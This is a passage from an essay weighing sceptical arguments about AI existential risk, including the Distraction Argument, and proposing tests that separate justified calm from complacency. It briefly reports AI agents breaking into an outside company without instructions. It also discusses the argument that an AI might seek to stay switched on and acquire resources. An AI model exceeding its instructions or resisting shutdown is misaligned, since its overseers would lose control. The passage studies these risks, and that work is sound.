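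Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) avoided the genetic fallacy by assessing the quality of the arguments themselves. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to measure, and few of the 81 considered politics or the power of large companies. The review leaves out preprints, where much AI research first appears, and its search ended in September 2024. It also illustrates the hazards of guessing at motives. Bareis and colleagues say that Marc Andreessen's ties to the vice president helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen dismisses existential risk as a slogan in his manifesto.

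### Sceptical arguments that need an answer

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is probably the most popular of these criticisms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it has to reject at least one of them.

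Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of both the money and the fear. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI training in 2023. His job is a reason to check the argument carefully, which readers can do without trusting him. It remains more plausible that talk of extinction distracts parliaments from present harms, because their time is scarce, than that it distracts people reading headlines in online experiments.

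The Distraction Argument is about priorities, not the size of the danger. Someone could accept every step and still believe that AI may kill everyone, in which case the distraction might be worthwhile. People can also answer the argument by preparing for both kinds of harm.

Other sceptical arguments do concern the danger itself. Swoboda and colleagues also discuss the Argument from Human Frailty, according to which the fault lies with people rather than machines, and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, according to which people will have chances to step in before AI gets out of control. The first may only move the problem, since a tool that careless people will misuse still needs safeguards. The second deserves a fuller reply. LeCun makes a similar argument when he compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of small improvements. Answering him requires showing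 that AI could advance too fast for such corrections, or that competition will stop companies from making them. The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to both sides, because OpenAI did correct its safeguards, but only after the attack was over.

Grba offers a different objection, that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its purpose. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the usual reply, that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help with almost any goal, so an AI might seek both without valuing power for its own sake. Tests can partly answer whether real systems behave like this. Grba also links ideas of superintelligence to infantile fantasies of omnipotence, but tests of AI systems provide no evidence for or against that link.

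### Telling justified calm from complacency

A complacent person prepares less than her own evidence warrants, so a test for complacency should start from her own estimates. Suppose an official puts the chance of a $100 billion AI disaster at 5% and agrees that compulsory incident reports would lower it to 4.9%. The reports should then be worth $100 million to her. If they cost $50 million and she opposes them, she either has some other objection or is complacent. A colleague who thinks the reports would lower the chance from 0.1% to 0.098% would value them at $2 million, and could consistently oppose them.

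The figures may also be a product of bias, and the best check is whether a person said in advance what would change her mind, and then changed it when that happened. Imagine a sceptic who wrote in January 2026 that he would support compulsory incident reports if AI agents broke into an outside company without instructions to do so. In July they did. If he supported the reports in August, his earlier calm had depended on evidence. If he said instead that a break-in from a faulty test environment doesn't count, he would have to explain why he didn't make that exception in January. He might have a good explanation, as Hofstadter did for dropping chess. But after two or three such exceptions, it would be fair to conclude that he would stay calm whatever happened. This test doesn't count against a sceptic whose named event has not occurred.

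Narayanan and Kapoor do fairly well by this standard. They have named developments that could prove them wrong, and they have already changed their minds about how fast AI is spreading. Their joint statement with their main opponents also counts in their favour, because people who can describe an opposing argument in terms its supporters accept have at least understood it.

The same questions apply to alarm, but waiting is a slow way to answer them. Hubinger's estimate gives humanity up to a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against it. He and his critics could learn more by agreeing now on earlier signs to watch for, such as whether AI agents exceed their instructions more or less often as they become more capable.
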